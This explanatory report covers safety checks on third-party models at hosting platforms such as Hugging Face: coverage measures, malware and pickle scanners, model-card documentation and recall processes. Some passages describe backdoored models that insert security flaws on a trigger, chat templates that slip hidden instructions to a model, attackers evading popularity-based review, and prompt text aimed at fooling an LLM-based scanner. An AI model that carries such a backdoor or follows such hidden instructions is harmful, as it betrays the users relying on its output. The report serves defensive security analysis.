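# Safety Checks on Third-Party Models: Coverage Gaps and the Responsibility of Hosting Platforms

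## Model hubs, package registries and the meaning of coverage

A model hub is a website where outside publishers upload AI models for other people to download or run. Hugging Face operates the most widely used one. An upload consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights come with a settings file, a written description and sometimes program code, and the whole bundle is called a repository. The publisher is the person or organisation whose account holds the repository. The host is the organisation that operates the site.

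Package registries are a similar, long-established kind of site for ordinary software. Programmers' tools install packages by name from registries such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Large cloud providers also keep model catalogues, which list their own and other companies' models that customers can deploy on the provider's machines. The operators of registries and catalogues are hosts too.

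Nearly anyone with an account can publish on a hub, and hosts closely examine only a small share of uploads. Coverage measures how much they check, but it needs a careful definition because a host could scan every uploaded file for malicious code and still test the behaviour of very few models.

### From upload to use

DeepForest, a Python package that finds tree crowns in images, relies on a model from Hugging Face. The publisher, an account called weecology, put the model's files in a repository there named deepforest-tree, and the hub then listed the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes the record that each listing has. It contains an identifier that joins the author's name to the model's, tags, counts of likes and downloads, and a "trending score" that Hugging Face uses to rank models on its site.

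For most users, software fetches the files without anyone opening the listing. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* documents a function that downloads a file from a repository and keeps a copy on the user's disk. According to DeepForest's *How do I load a pretrained model from Hugging Face?*, the package's loader fetches the "main" version of "weecology/deepforest-tree" unless the user names another model or version. "Main" means the state of the repository at the time of download. An ecologist can therefore run a stranger's model without seeing the publisher's name. The loader then rebuilds the model in memory from the files, and with some file formats this step can also run code that the publisher placed inside the file.

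Software packages reach users in a similar way. In August 2023 Daniel Falbel published a package called hfhub on CRAN, the main registry for the programming language R. The entry, Falbel (2023), *Hugging Face Hub Interface*, gives a version number (0.1.1), a maintainer with an email address, a licence and a list of nine other packages that hfhub needs. When a programmer installs hfhub by name, the install tool also fetches any of those nine that are missing. The programmer's own code then loads hfhub. Because hfhub downloads models from Hugging Face, a script that uses it depends on both CRAN and Hugging Face.

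With both model hubs and package registries, a user types a name, or lets a program supply one, and downloads files from someone else's account. The download is the newest version by default. The differences between hubs and registries matter more than these similarities for what a reviewer can do.

Names work differently, to begin with. A package on CRAN or PyPI has a single name that no other package can share. A hub address usually puts the account name in front, so two publishers can each offer a model called deepforest-tree, and the user has to get both halves right. (A few early models, such as gpt2, have gone by a bare name.)

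Versions are less fixed on a model hub than in a package registry. A developer who requests hfhub 0.1.1 gets one particular release, but one who requests "main" from a hub gets whatever the publisher last put there, so a review of last month's files does not apply to this month's. The developer can avoid this by giving a commit hash, which identifies one fixed state of the repository. NVIDIA's *hf download utils*, the documentation for another download tool, lists this option, but that tool also defaults to the latest main branch.

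A package lists its dependencies, and an installer fetches them. With models, a publisher more often copies an existing one, trains it further and uploads the result as a new repository. Publishers have made more than 170,000 such derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. When the original publisher fixes a fault, most of the copies still have it.

The largest difference between packages and models is that a reviewer can read a package's source code, at least where the publisher supplies it, but cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights. The weights are millions or billions of numbers, so the reviewer has to run the model and observe its behavior.

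### The size and ownership of Hugging Face

Hugging Face holds more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (applications that let visitors run a model in the browser). These figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report. Users added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or more than 6,500 a day. That total must include datasets and Spaces, since model repositories grew only from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which cites the company's summer review. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories.

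On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promised that the hub would stay open to models from every builder and would not require Nvidia hardware. He also listed safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but did not name any particular check. Huang says Nvidia is already the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models, so the purchase would put the host and its largest contributor under one owner. The deal has not closed. As of December 4, it still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies were aiming to close in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

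### Three hazards

A model from a hub can do harm in three ways, and a check that catches one may be useless against another.

A **malicious file** attacks the computer of whoever loads it. It might copy stored passwords or open a connection that lets an intruder send commands. The repository may contain a working model or no real model at all. Because the malicious content is in the file itself, a scanner (a program that inspects uploaded files for signs of such content) has some chance of finding it without running the model.

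**Concealed behaviour** means that a model secretly acts differently from how its publisher describes it. For example, a coding model might write sound programs but insert a security flaw whenever a request mentions a particular bank. Its file contains only weights, so a scanner that looks for malicious code would find nothing. Testers would have to run the model and think to mention the bank.

A model with a **harmful capability** works as described, but its use harms other people. One example is a model that turns ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. A model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests may also belong in this category. A host can sometimes recognise such a model from its description alone. Deciding whether to remove it is harder, because it may have legitimate uses and the person downloading it has no reason to complain.

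A misleading name, such as one that differs by one letter from a famous publisher's, can lead someone to download a malicious file or a model with concealed behaviour by mistake. The name is a way of delivering those hazards rather than a separate hazard.

### Storing, recommending and running

A host's options for dealing with these hazards depend on its role in getting the model to the user. At a minimum, it stores the files and sends them to anyone who requests them by name, which is all the DeepForest user needs. After a user downloads the files, the host can delete its own copy but not the user's.

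A host that ranks, features or suggests models also recommends them, as Hugging Face does with its trending score. A recommendation can bring an obscure upload to a large audience, but a model that attracts attention may not be widely used. The analyst firm theCUBE Research noted that, of the 25 repositories with the most downloads in 2026 and the 25 with the most likes, only one was on both lists. A host that promises to review "popular" models therefore has to specify whether it means the most downloaded or the most liked.

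When a host runs a model on its own machines, the user sends a request and receives the output. Model catalogues work this way when a customer deploys a model on the provider's machines, and so do Spaces. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) traced which hub models Spaces used at the time. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in 1,747 Spaces and only two other models appeared in 1,000 or more, while at least half of the models appeared in a single Space. A visitor to a Space does not load the model's files, so a malicious file endangers the host's machines before the visitor's. Concealed behaviour and harmful capability still reach the visitor or third parties through the output. The host can switch the model off for everyone at once, which a host that only stores files cannot do.

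### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of uploads, or of downloads, that receives a given check for a given hazard at a given stage. The stage may be upload, a later rescan, download, loading the file or running the model. A coverage figure means little unless all of these are specified. For example, a hub that scans every file for malicious code on upload has full coverage for that hazard, at that stage, by that check, but it may have no coverage for concealed behaviour.

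The choice between uploads and downloads gives two different fractions:

- Coverage by uploads = repositories checked ÷ all repositories.
- Coverage by downloads = downloads of the checked repositories ÷ all downloads.

Coverage by downloads and coverage by uploads would be equal if every repository had the same number of downloads. On Hugging Face, they differ greatly. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80 percent of all downloads. In Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, 1.5 percent of model repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. A host that reviewed that 1.5 percent, around 44,000 repositories, would reach 99.2 percent coverage by downloads but 1.5 percent by uploads. The other 98.5 percent of repositories form the long tail, where each gets few downloads and little scrutiny.

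Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that about half of its models had fewer than 200 total downloads, and the summer figure was 85.6 percent. New uploads cannot explain the increase, because the share would have reached only about 60 percent even if every model added between January and July had stayed under 200 downloads. The method of counting has probably changed.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) argues that cleaned download counts are by far the most reliable sign of adoption available. But as Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, downloads count file retrievals. One company's automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times, and a Space with a large audience may need to fetch its model only once.

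Like hosts, researchers have to choose which models to examine. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) collected the records of 555,755 model repositories but analysed only the 4,023 most downloaded, about 0.7 percent, because downloading and examining all of them would have taken too much computing. The study gives this sample a 98 percent confidence level and a 2 percent margin of error, but those figures would hold only if the repositories had been drawn at random. The sample provides good information about the most popular models and hardly any about the many less popular ones.

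Suppose a hub has 1 million repositories and 20 million downloads a month, and the most downloaded 1 percent of repositories receive 95 percent of the downloads. The host reviews only that 1 percent.

| Invented example | Repositories | Downloads a month | Average per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 10,000 | 19,000,000 | 1,900 |
| Not reviewed | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1 |

Coverage is 95 percent when measured by downloads but 1 percent when measured by uploads, and repositories that nobody has reviewed still account for 1 million downloads a month. The host may reasonably answer that it has focused on the repositories people use most. That is a good answer for honest mistakes, because faults that occur at random across repositories do most of their damage in the popular ones.

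Attackers, however, choose where to publish. If they know that review begins at the top 1 percent, they can stay below it, and a review covering 95 percent of downloads would catch none of their uploads. A link in a tutorial or a name close to a famous one can bring a few hundred people to a repository, well above the average of one download a month but still far below the threshold. A new repository starts with no downloads, so a review triggered by popularity comes after the first victims. Reviewing 10,000 repositories at random would cover only about 1 percent of downloads, but attackers could not escape it by staying small. A host could sensibly combine random review with review of the most popular repositories.

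The better denominator also depends on the hazard. A malicious file harms the people who load it, so downloads are a fair guide to the damage. A harmful capability hurts third parties, and a single download by the wrong person may be enough to cause that harm. Download counts also give the largest models very little weight. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. A host could leave all of these largest models untested for dangerous abilities and still report 99 percent coverage by downloads.

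## What each host checks, and what it leaves unchecked

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code, so its coverage of that hazard at upload is close to complete. The scans do not test how a model behaves. Hugging Face's documentation describes warning users when a scanner finds something, but not blocking the download. At least one smaller host blocks suspicious files, and package registries have better ways to handle a bad upload that people have already installed.

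### The scanners at Hugging Face

Hugging Face starts a scan whenever a publisher makes a commit, which is a saved change to the repository. According to its *Malware Scanning* documentation, every file goes through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Because later commits also trigger scans, a publisher cannot avoid scanning by uploading a clean file and replacing it later. The result appears as a badge beside the file, usually within a few minutes. A missing badge may mean that the scan is pending or has failed. The documentation does not mention holding the file back until the scan finishes, so a program that requests "main" just after a commit may receive a file that has not been fully scanned.

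Hugging Face runs a separate scan on pickle files. Pickle is a Python file format that can run code when a file is loaded, and PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has long saved weights in it by default. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and some of these instructions import and call Python functions. If a file imports and calls `exec`, which runs text as a program, loading the file runs whatever code the publisher put there. The scan, described in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, reads the instructions without running them, lists the imported functions next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a "best-effort" basis and tells users that they are responsible for checking files themselves.

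Several security companies add their own scans:

- Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV. The original version did not detect malicious pickle files, but Cisco states that the new one covers the .pt and .pkl files that often contain them.
- JFrog's scanner looks for code inside model files and then analyses what the code does. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* gives the reason for the extra step, which is that code inside a weights file is not always malicious.
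- Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, also draws on reports from outside researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws, according to an older page of Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation.
- VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on Hugging Face's file pages. VirusTotal (2025) includes datasets as well as models.

| Scanner | Files examined | What it looks for |
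|---|---|---|
| ClamAV with Cisco's update | Every public file | Malware, including malicious pickle files |
| Hugging Face's import scan | Pickle files | Imports of dangerous functions |
| JFrog | Model files | Code whose purpose is malicious |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Pickle, Keras and some other model formats | Ways of making a model file run code |
| VirusTotal | Model files, datasets and related files | Signs of malware, with a link to a public report |

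All five scanners look for files that attack the computer. A sixth scanner of the same kind might catch more malicious files, but it still wouldn't check for concealed behaviour or harmful capability.

Even for malicious files, the documentation is unclear about whether scans cover private and gated repositories. Cisco's description refers to public files. Hugging Face writes of "every file of your repositories", which could include private ones, but it does not mention gated repositories, where users must request access before downloading. A company that shares models between its teams through a private repository therefore cannot tell from these pages whether a scanner would find an infected file.

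Large models often come in files bigger than ClamAV's limit of 2 gigabytes per file. Hugging Face's scanning documentation also does not explain whether the hub splits such files, scans only part of them or relies on the other scanners. A user building a similar scanner asked how the hub dealt with the limit in *ClamAV*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum.

Every check also depends on the host's own security. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into the company's internal systems in July, though the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

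### Warning users or blocking the download

A warning only helps someone who sees it. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes Hugging Face's warning as a little tag next to the file, visible to users browsing the hub. VirusTotal's results also appear when someone opens a file's page. An ecologist who loads the DeepForest model through its Python package doesn't open that page, so they see neither the tag nor the results.

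The scan and the warning can therefore have very different coverage. Suppose a repository contains a malicious file, and programs make 950 of its 1,000 downloads. The scanner has examined the file and found the problem, which is full coverage by any count of uploads or downloads. The tag can reach at most 50 of the 1,000 downloaders. (It reaches none if the scanner misses the file, as happened when Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle as a test.)

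Arc en Ciel, a small host of image-generation models, has a stricter rule. According to its *trust* page, only files with a "clean" scan result are eligible for normal download. The site runs ClamAV on pickle files and tries loading them in a restricted mode, but keeps them out of normal delivery even if they pass. Every weights file it currently delivers is in another format. If a listing refers to a file on another site, Arc en Ciel blocks that file until it has a local copy and has verified it. These are the host's own statements about its practice, but they show that a model host can make the scan a condition of download.

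This rule is easier for a small image-model site to follow than for Hugging Face. Safetensors, a format that stores only weights and cannot run code when loaded, is already common for image models. Hugging Face also hosts years of older research models in pickle, a format it acknowledges "isn't going anywhere soon". Blocking all of those files would break a lot of working software, and JFrog's experience suggests that blocking every file that contains code would also catch harmless ones. A large hub could instead hold back only the files that a scanner flags as malicious, and continue to warn about those that merely contain code. A researcher with a good reason to download a malicious sample could still request it explicitly.

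Civitai, a larger hub for image models, also uses ClamAV. *ModelClamScan*, an entry in Civitai's developer reference, describes a function that runs the antivirus program on a model file. The entry does not specify whether the function runs on every upload or what happens to a file that fails.

Cloud providers choose which models to put in their catalogues, so they can also check models before release. Microsoft announced in March 2025 that it scans its highest-visibility models for malware, vulnerabilities and signs of tampering before release, and marks the scanned models on their pages. Other models in the catalogue may not have been scanned, so a customer who picks a more obscure one has to check for the mark.

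### What the labels certify

Hubs attach several labels to files and publishers, and a user could take any of them to mean "safe". Each one certifies something narrower.

An "ok" badge on a Hugging Face file means that a scanner found nothing it recognised as malicious. A file can get this badge without anyone having looked at the model or run it.

A "Dangerous" label does not prove an attack either. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* compares Hugging Face's label with the findings of Xray, JFrog's own scanner. Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when Xray does not consider it malicious, or leave a model unmarked when Xray does. A company that blocks everything labelled "Dangerous" would lose some harmless models and still let some malicious ones through.

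A publisher can sign a commit with a secret key, and other people can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key made the change. Hugging Face says that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Signatures help users who already trust the publisher, because they rule out a stranger who has broken into the account but does not have the key. They do not stop a dishonest publisher from signing a malicious file.

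Recommendations are the weakest evidence that a platform has checked a model. A high place in Hugging Face's trending list reflects popularity, not a review. Users also need to know what "verified" means on any platform before relying on it. It might refer to the publisher's identity, the result of a file scan, or a test confirming that the model runs on the provider's machines.

### How downloads concentrate on a few models

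The scans described so far are quick and need little enough computing to run on every upload. Testing a model's behaviour takes much more of both time and computing, so a host would have to choose which models to test, and popular models are the obvious place to start. How much this achieves depends on how concentrated downloads are among a few models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, whose authors include Hugging Face staff with access to its internal logs, gives a less extreme picture than the company's summer 2026 figures. The study covers June 2020 to August 2025 and counts only one download per user per day, which removes many of the repeated requests that automated systems make. Its results divide the hub's 1.88 million models into three groups:

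| Group | Models | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| In the weekly top 200 at least once | 2,875 | 49.6% |
| Other models with at least 200 downloads | about 848,000 | 48.0% |
| Models with fewer than 200 downloads | about 1,030,000 | 2.4% |

The middle group matters most for a host planning reviews. By the study's count, a host would have to review about 851,000 models to cover 97.6 percent of downloads, whereas in the summer 2026 figures, about 44,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads. The two figures are not directly comparable because their dates and methods differ. Still, a host that reports coverage by raw downloads probably overstates how many of its users it protects, because automated systems inflate the count.

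Hugging Face's spring 2026 report overstates how concentrated downloads are. It attributes 49.6 percent of them to the 200 most downloaded models, but the study attributes that share to 2,875 models, all those that made the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. A host that reviewed only the current top 200 would cover a smaller share of downloads than the report implies.

In the 264 weeks after the first, another 2,675 models entered the top 200, or about ten a week. A host that tested ten new models a week could have examined all the models behind half of the downloads, although it would also have had to retest them whenever their publishers changed the weights. That is a modest workload for a company of Hugging Face's size, but it would leave most of the 848,000 models in the middle group untested, and together those get almost as many downloads.

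Reviewers who choose models by popularity can also pick the wrong ones. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its software tests, so the model's download count greatly overstates how widely it is used. To reduce this effect, the study also calculates shares using only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

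On that measure, users unaffiliated with any organisation published the models behind 38.7 percent of all downloads, more than any single country's organisations. Repositories named "misc" and "dependencies" each account for almost 1 percent. A host that reviewed only models from well-known laboratories would miss much of what people download.

### How many models have safety documentation

For most uploads, the only information about a model's behaviour comes from its publisher, in the model card. This is the written description on the repository's page, and it may cover the model's purpose, training data, test results and known problems. A careful user can learn from the card what the publisher tested and what the model should not be used for. But the card is not a check by the host, and a dishonest publisher can write a reassuring one.

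*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found model cards for 99.6 percent of them and safety-specific content in 75.2 percent. The study searched the cards for terms from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency, and counted a card in a safety category if it contained at least one matching term. A card could presumably match by stating that the publisher had not tested for bias, so the 75.2 percent is best read as an upper limit on how many contain useful safety information.

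Smaller studies of card contents support that reading. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 cards from models of different types and sizes. More than 90 percent gave evaluation metrics, which usually measure task performance. About 65 percent mentioned a safety evaluation, often only superficially. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), 12 of 18 sampled cards from popular models covered intended use, limits or risks. Eighteen cards are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is close to the other two.

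The rates are much lower among less popular models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study by Pepe and colleagues of 159,000 Hugging Face models, of which 18 percent reported information about bias and 14 percent disclosed their training datasets. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which fewer than half of the models had a model card. Both cited studies are older than the studies of popular models, so some of the difference may come from changes over time.

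*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest recent measurement. A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what a piece of software or a model contains, including its name, version, licence and training data. The researchers collected the records of 2.94 million models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads (about 3.3 percent of the hub), and used an existing tool to generate an inventory for each from its public repository. Only 9.76 percent of the inventories contained an assessment of safety risks and 16.74 percent listed technical limitations, while 73 percent had a licence and 39 percent named a dataset.

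The tool probably missed some information that a human reader would find. It produced a meaningful description for only 211 of the 97,940 models, yet nearly all of the 500 most downloaded models have cards, and most of those cards presumably describe the model. The low figures therefore measure what software can extract from a repository, which is less than what the publisher wrote. That limit still matters to a company that relies on software to screen the hundreds of models it uses.

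| Models examined | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 most downloaded | Safety-specific content in the card | 75.2% | *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* |
| 100 varied models | Any mention of safety evaluation | about 65% | *AI Transparency Atlas* |
| 159,000 models | Information about bias | 18% | Pepe and colleagues, cited in *When Models Meet Users* |
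| 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Safety-risk field that software could extract | 9.76% | Erfan and colleagues |

The four studies counted different things, so the table cannot show exactly how quickly documentation declines with popularity. Datasets provide better evidence of the pattern because one study used the same measure for popular and unpopular ones. *Studying AI Act Mentions* reports that Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86 percent of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face but for only 7.9 percent of those with no downloads. If models follow the same pattern, rarely downloaded models lack publishers' warnings as well as outside review. Low documentation could be a cause of low downloads as well as a result, since people may avoid undocumented uploads.

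Developers of popular models also disclose less about their training data than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. For most downloads, users can therefore no longer inspect the training data to find the source of a model's odd behaviour.

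### What happens after a bad upload is found

Some malicious uploads will get past any scanner. The harm depends on how quickly the host stops further downloads and whether people who already have the file learn that it is malicious. Package registries have dealt with this problem for years.

On PyPI, a signed-in user can report a package as malware from the package's page. An administrator can then quarantine the package, which prevents installers from fetching it and its owner from changing it. The administrator later deletes the package if the report was right, or restores it if the report was mistaken. Quarantine lets PyPI act on a credible report before the investigation is over, because a wrong decision takes the project offline for some hours instead of deleting it.

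When npm's staff confirm a report of malware, they replace the package with a harmless placeholder under the same name and publish an advisory, a public record that identifies the package and the affected versions. Advisories are useful mainly because software can read them. When a programmer installs packages, npm compares the project's whole list of packages with the known advisories and reports any matches. Programmers can check PyPI packages in a similar way with a separate tool such as pip-audit. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, also maintains a public database of malicious packages from both registries.

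Neither registry can notify everyone who installed a bad package, because people can download public packages without an account. The advisory, which is the closest thing to a recall, reaches programmers who check their projects again after it is published, but not the owner of a server that hasn't been checked since it installed the package.

Hugging Face has some of these pieces. Its pickle documentation gives an email address for reporting unsafe files, and the hub can flag a file or take down a repository. The malware documentation advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". That works for later visitors, but someone who had already downloaded the file and returned to the page would see a repository marked safe, with no warning that their copy is infected.

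Deleting the file may not remove it from the hub, because Hugging Face's repositories use Git, which keeps earlier versions of files unless the owner rewrites the history. A developer who specified a commit hash to protect against unexpected changes could keep downloading the infected version. An advisory that named the affected commits would solve this, because a download tool could check the hash against it before fetching anything. The scanning documentation does not describe such an advisory or any notice to people who had already downloaded the file.

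The closest equivalent comes from security companies. According to JFrog, Xray scans public models every few hours and adds its findings to a database of known malicious models. A company that uses Xray can therefore learn that a model it relies on has become suspect. An ecologist or a student who downloads the same model without Xray gets no such notice, whereas anyone who uses npm can see its advisories for free.

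A public advisory system for models could build on the inventories that Erfan and colleagues generated. All 97,940 contain the model's name, version and a standard identifier. A company with an inventory like this for each model it uses could automatically compare them with a public list, much as npm does with packages. The safety fields are mostly empty, but a recall only needs to identify the model. The public list and download tools that check it by default are still missing.

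Derivative models would be harder to recall. If a popular model turned out to contain concealed behaviour, an advisory would also have to reach people using versions that other publishers had trained further or compressed. Hugging Face lets publishers declare which model they started from, but its records often lack this information, which is partly why *Economies of Open Intelligence* used human annotators. An advisory based only on these declarations would miss the undeclared versions.

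When a repository is gated, people have to request access through an account, so the host knows who was able to download the model and could contact all of them directly. Most models are not gated, and requiring an account for every download would interrupt the automated systems that fetch models. A host could instead let users subscribe to safety notices for the models they use.

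## Malicious files and the limits of scanning

Scanners find malicious files, which are built to harm the computer or data of anyone who loads or runs them. But almost every upload on a hub is harmless, so even an accurate scanner raises far more false alarms than true ones. Most published counts of "unsafe" models are counts of all alarms, including the false ones.

### Malicious, suspicious, vulnerable or in an unsafe format

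Scanners and news reports often group malicious files with others that nobody built to do harm:

- A file in an **unsafe format** could carry code that runs on loading, whether or not it does. Pickle is the main example. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929 of them. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.
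- A **suspicious** file has a feature that malicious files often have, such as a call to a function that can start other programs. Someone still has to find out what the call does in that file.
- A **vulnerable** file or program has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, even if nobody has. One researcher uploaded a 44-byte file to demonstrate a missing size check in a program that reads models. A user reported it as suspicious in Lionhearrtt's *Illegal or restricted content*, a thread on the hub, and withdrew the complaint after an explanation.

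Researchers also upload harmless demonstrations of attacks, known as proofs of concept, and studies disagree about how to count them. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested scanners on 84 files that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. Sixteen only printed text, and four wrote harmless files. Ali and Case call a model malicious only if it does something harmful when it runs. JFrog (2025) also counts a model that opens the Windows calculator as malicious, because an attacker could replace the calculator with any other program.

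JFrog's definition suits a host deciding what to block, since ordinary users gain nothing from the files it covers. It is a poor basis for estimating how many people attackers have harmed.

### Why loading a pickle can run code

A program that loads a pickle file follows its instructions roughly like this:

1. The loader reads the instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top.
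2. An import instruction names a Python function or class. The loader fetches it from the software on the user's computer and puts it on the stack.
3. Other instructions add the values that the function needs.
4. A call instruction takes the function and its values off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
5. At the stop instruction, the loader returns the object on top of the stack, which is normally the finished model.

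The loader handles the call in step 4 the same way whether the call rebuilds an array of weights, as it might in a harmless file, or starts a program or opens a network connection, as it might in a malicious one. Hugging Face points out that a pickle can only refer to functions Python can already find and cannot define its own. This gives little protection, because `exec` is one of those functions and will run any Python code the pickle contains.

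The loader also runs each instruction as soon as it reaches it, so an attack near the start of a file works even if the rest is damaged and no model loads.

### How a GGUF file can carry hidden instructions

GGUF is a single-file format for running language models on one's own computer with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. The file starts with a header and a table of settings, followed by the weights. The weights are only numbers, and unlike loading a pickle, loading them does not call functions. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore classed GGUF as secure against code injection, as far as anyone knew at the time.

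One of the settings is the chat template, a small program that runs before every reply. It combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the single stretch of text that the language model reads. Users normally see their own message and the answer, but not the combined text.

A dishonest publisher can write a template that adds instructions to that text. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson, a researcher at the data-analysis company Splunk, describes a hypothetical template that tells a coding assistant to include a fixed default password whenever someone asks for a login system. The model's weights are identical to those of the honest version, so comparing them would not reveal the added instructions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that changing a template requires only ordinary file-editing tools, not access to the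 model's training.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine that stops them from starting other programs directly. The attack instead works through the model's output, when a person runs a command the model suggests or an AI agent with permission to run commands obeys the hidden instruction. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, in a separate file, so changing the weight format does not remove this risk.

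### How scanners judge a pickle file

Most pickle scanners check the functions a file imports against a list. ModelScan, from Protect AI, uses a list of dangerous functions and flags any file that imports one. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses a list of safe functions and flags any file that imports something else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, uses both kinds of list.

A scanner that flags only functions on a list of dangerous ones misses any that its maintainers did not think of, while a scanner that flags everything outside a list of safe functions also flags harmless models that use an unusual library. Both have trouble with functions that have harmless and malicious uses. For example, Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. Many image-detection models in the YOLO family need it to load, but an attacker can use it to reach a function that runs commands. A scanner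 that checks only for the name `getattr` cannot tell these uses apart.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, traces what loading the file would do. It uses the same loading software a user would to find the pickle instructions inside any archive or compressed file, then steps through the instructions itself. When it reaches a risky import or call, it records a symbol for the result without running the function and notes which later steps use that symbol. It then discards the routine steps, which removes almost 90 percent of the text on average. A language model reads the rest and classifies the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else.

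The researchers compared DITTO with the three list-based scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner could not open. All three older scanners failed to open seven malicious files with unusual packaging, so PickleScan did not catch everything, despite its zero. A user who assumes a file is safe because the scanner gave no warning would be exposed to those seven.

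The test also somewhat favours DITTO. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the 959 harmless files and had wrongly labelled another 21 "unsafe". The older scanners would probably do better on a random sample.

Results for the same scanner also vary between studies. Ali and Case found that Fickling caught only 2 of their 84 malicious files. Qin and colleagues included 83 of those files in their test, and Fickling missed hardly any. Ali and Case attribute the failures in their study to Fickling's trouble reading PyTorch archives, so a difference in version or setup may explain the conflicting results. Companies should therefore test a scanner on their own files before choosing it.

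DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them obvious proofs of concept. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. Some of the false alarms with the default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, came from verdicts that contradicted the model's reasoning. An attacker could also put text in a file to make the model classify it as harmless. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but this is weak evidence that DITTO would withstand a determined attacker.

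### Running the model and watching it

Ali and Case took another approach with ModelShield, which loads each model in an isolated process, gives it a made-up input and records the operations it requests from the operating system, such as opening a file, contacting another computer or starting a program. ModelShield then checks for harmful sequences of operations. For instance, it raises an alert if a model reads a file of stored passwords and sends data of about the same size to an outside address, but not if the model only reads the file.

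ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files in its accuracy test, but it missed 37 of the 84 files that others had labelled malicious. Most of the 37 did nothing harmful when they ran, but four targeted Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux. A host that relied on it would need a second setup to catch attacks on Windows users.

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between March 25 and May 5, 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and the researchers describe two of them as real-world malware. PickleScan caught 56 percent of the 41 and ModelScan 29 percent. Because ModelShield found these 41, the comparison does not measure how many malicious models ModelShield missed.

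A large host has enough computing power to run the slower scanners. DITTO takes about 4 seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the list-based scanners, and ModelShield finishes 90 percent of models within 35.5 seconds. At 35.5 seconds each, scanning the roughly 6,500 repositories that users add to Hugging Face every day would take about 64 hours of machine time, which three machines could do in a day. Scanning updated models too would take more machine time, but a company of Hugging Face's size could afford it.

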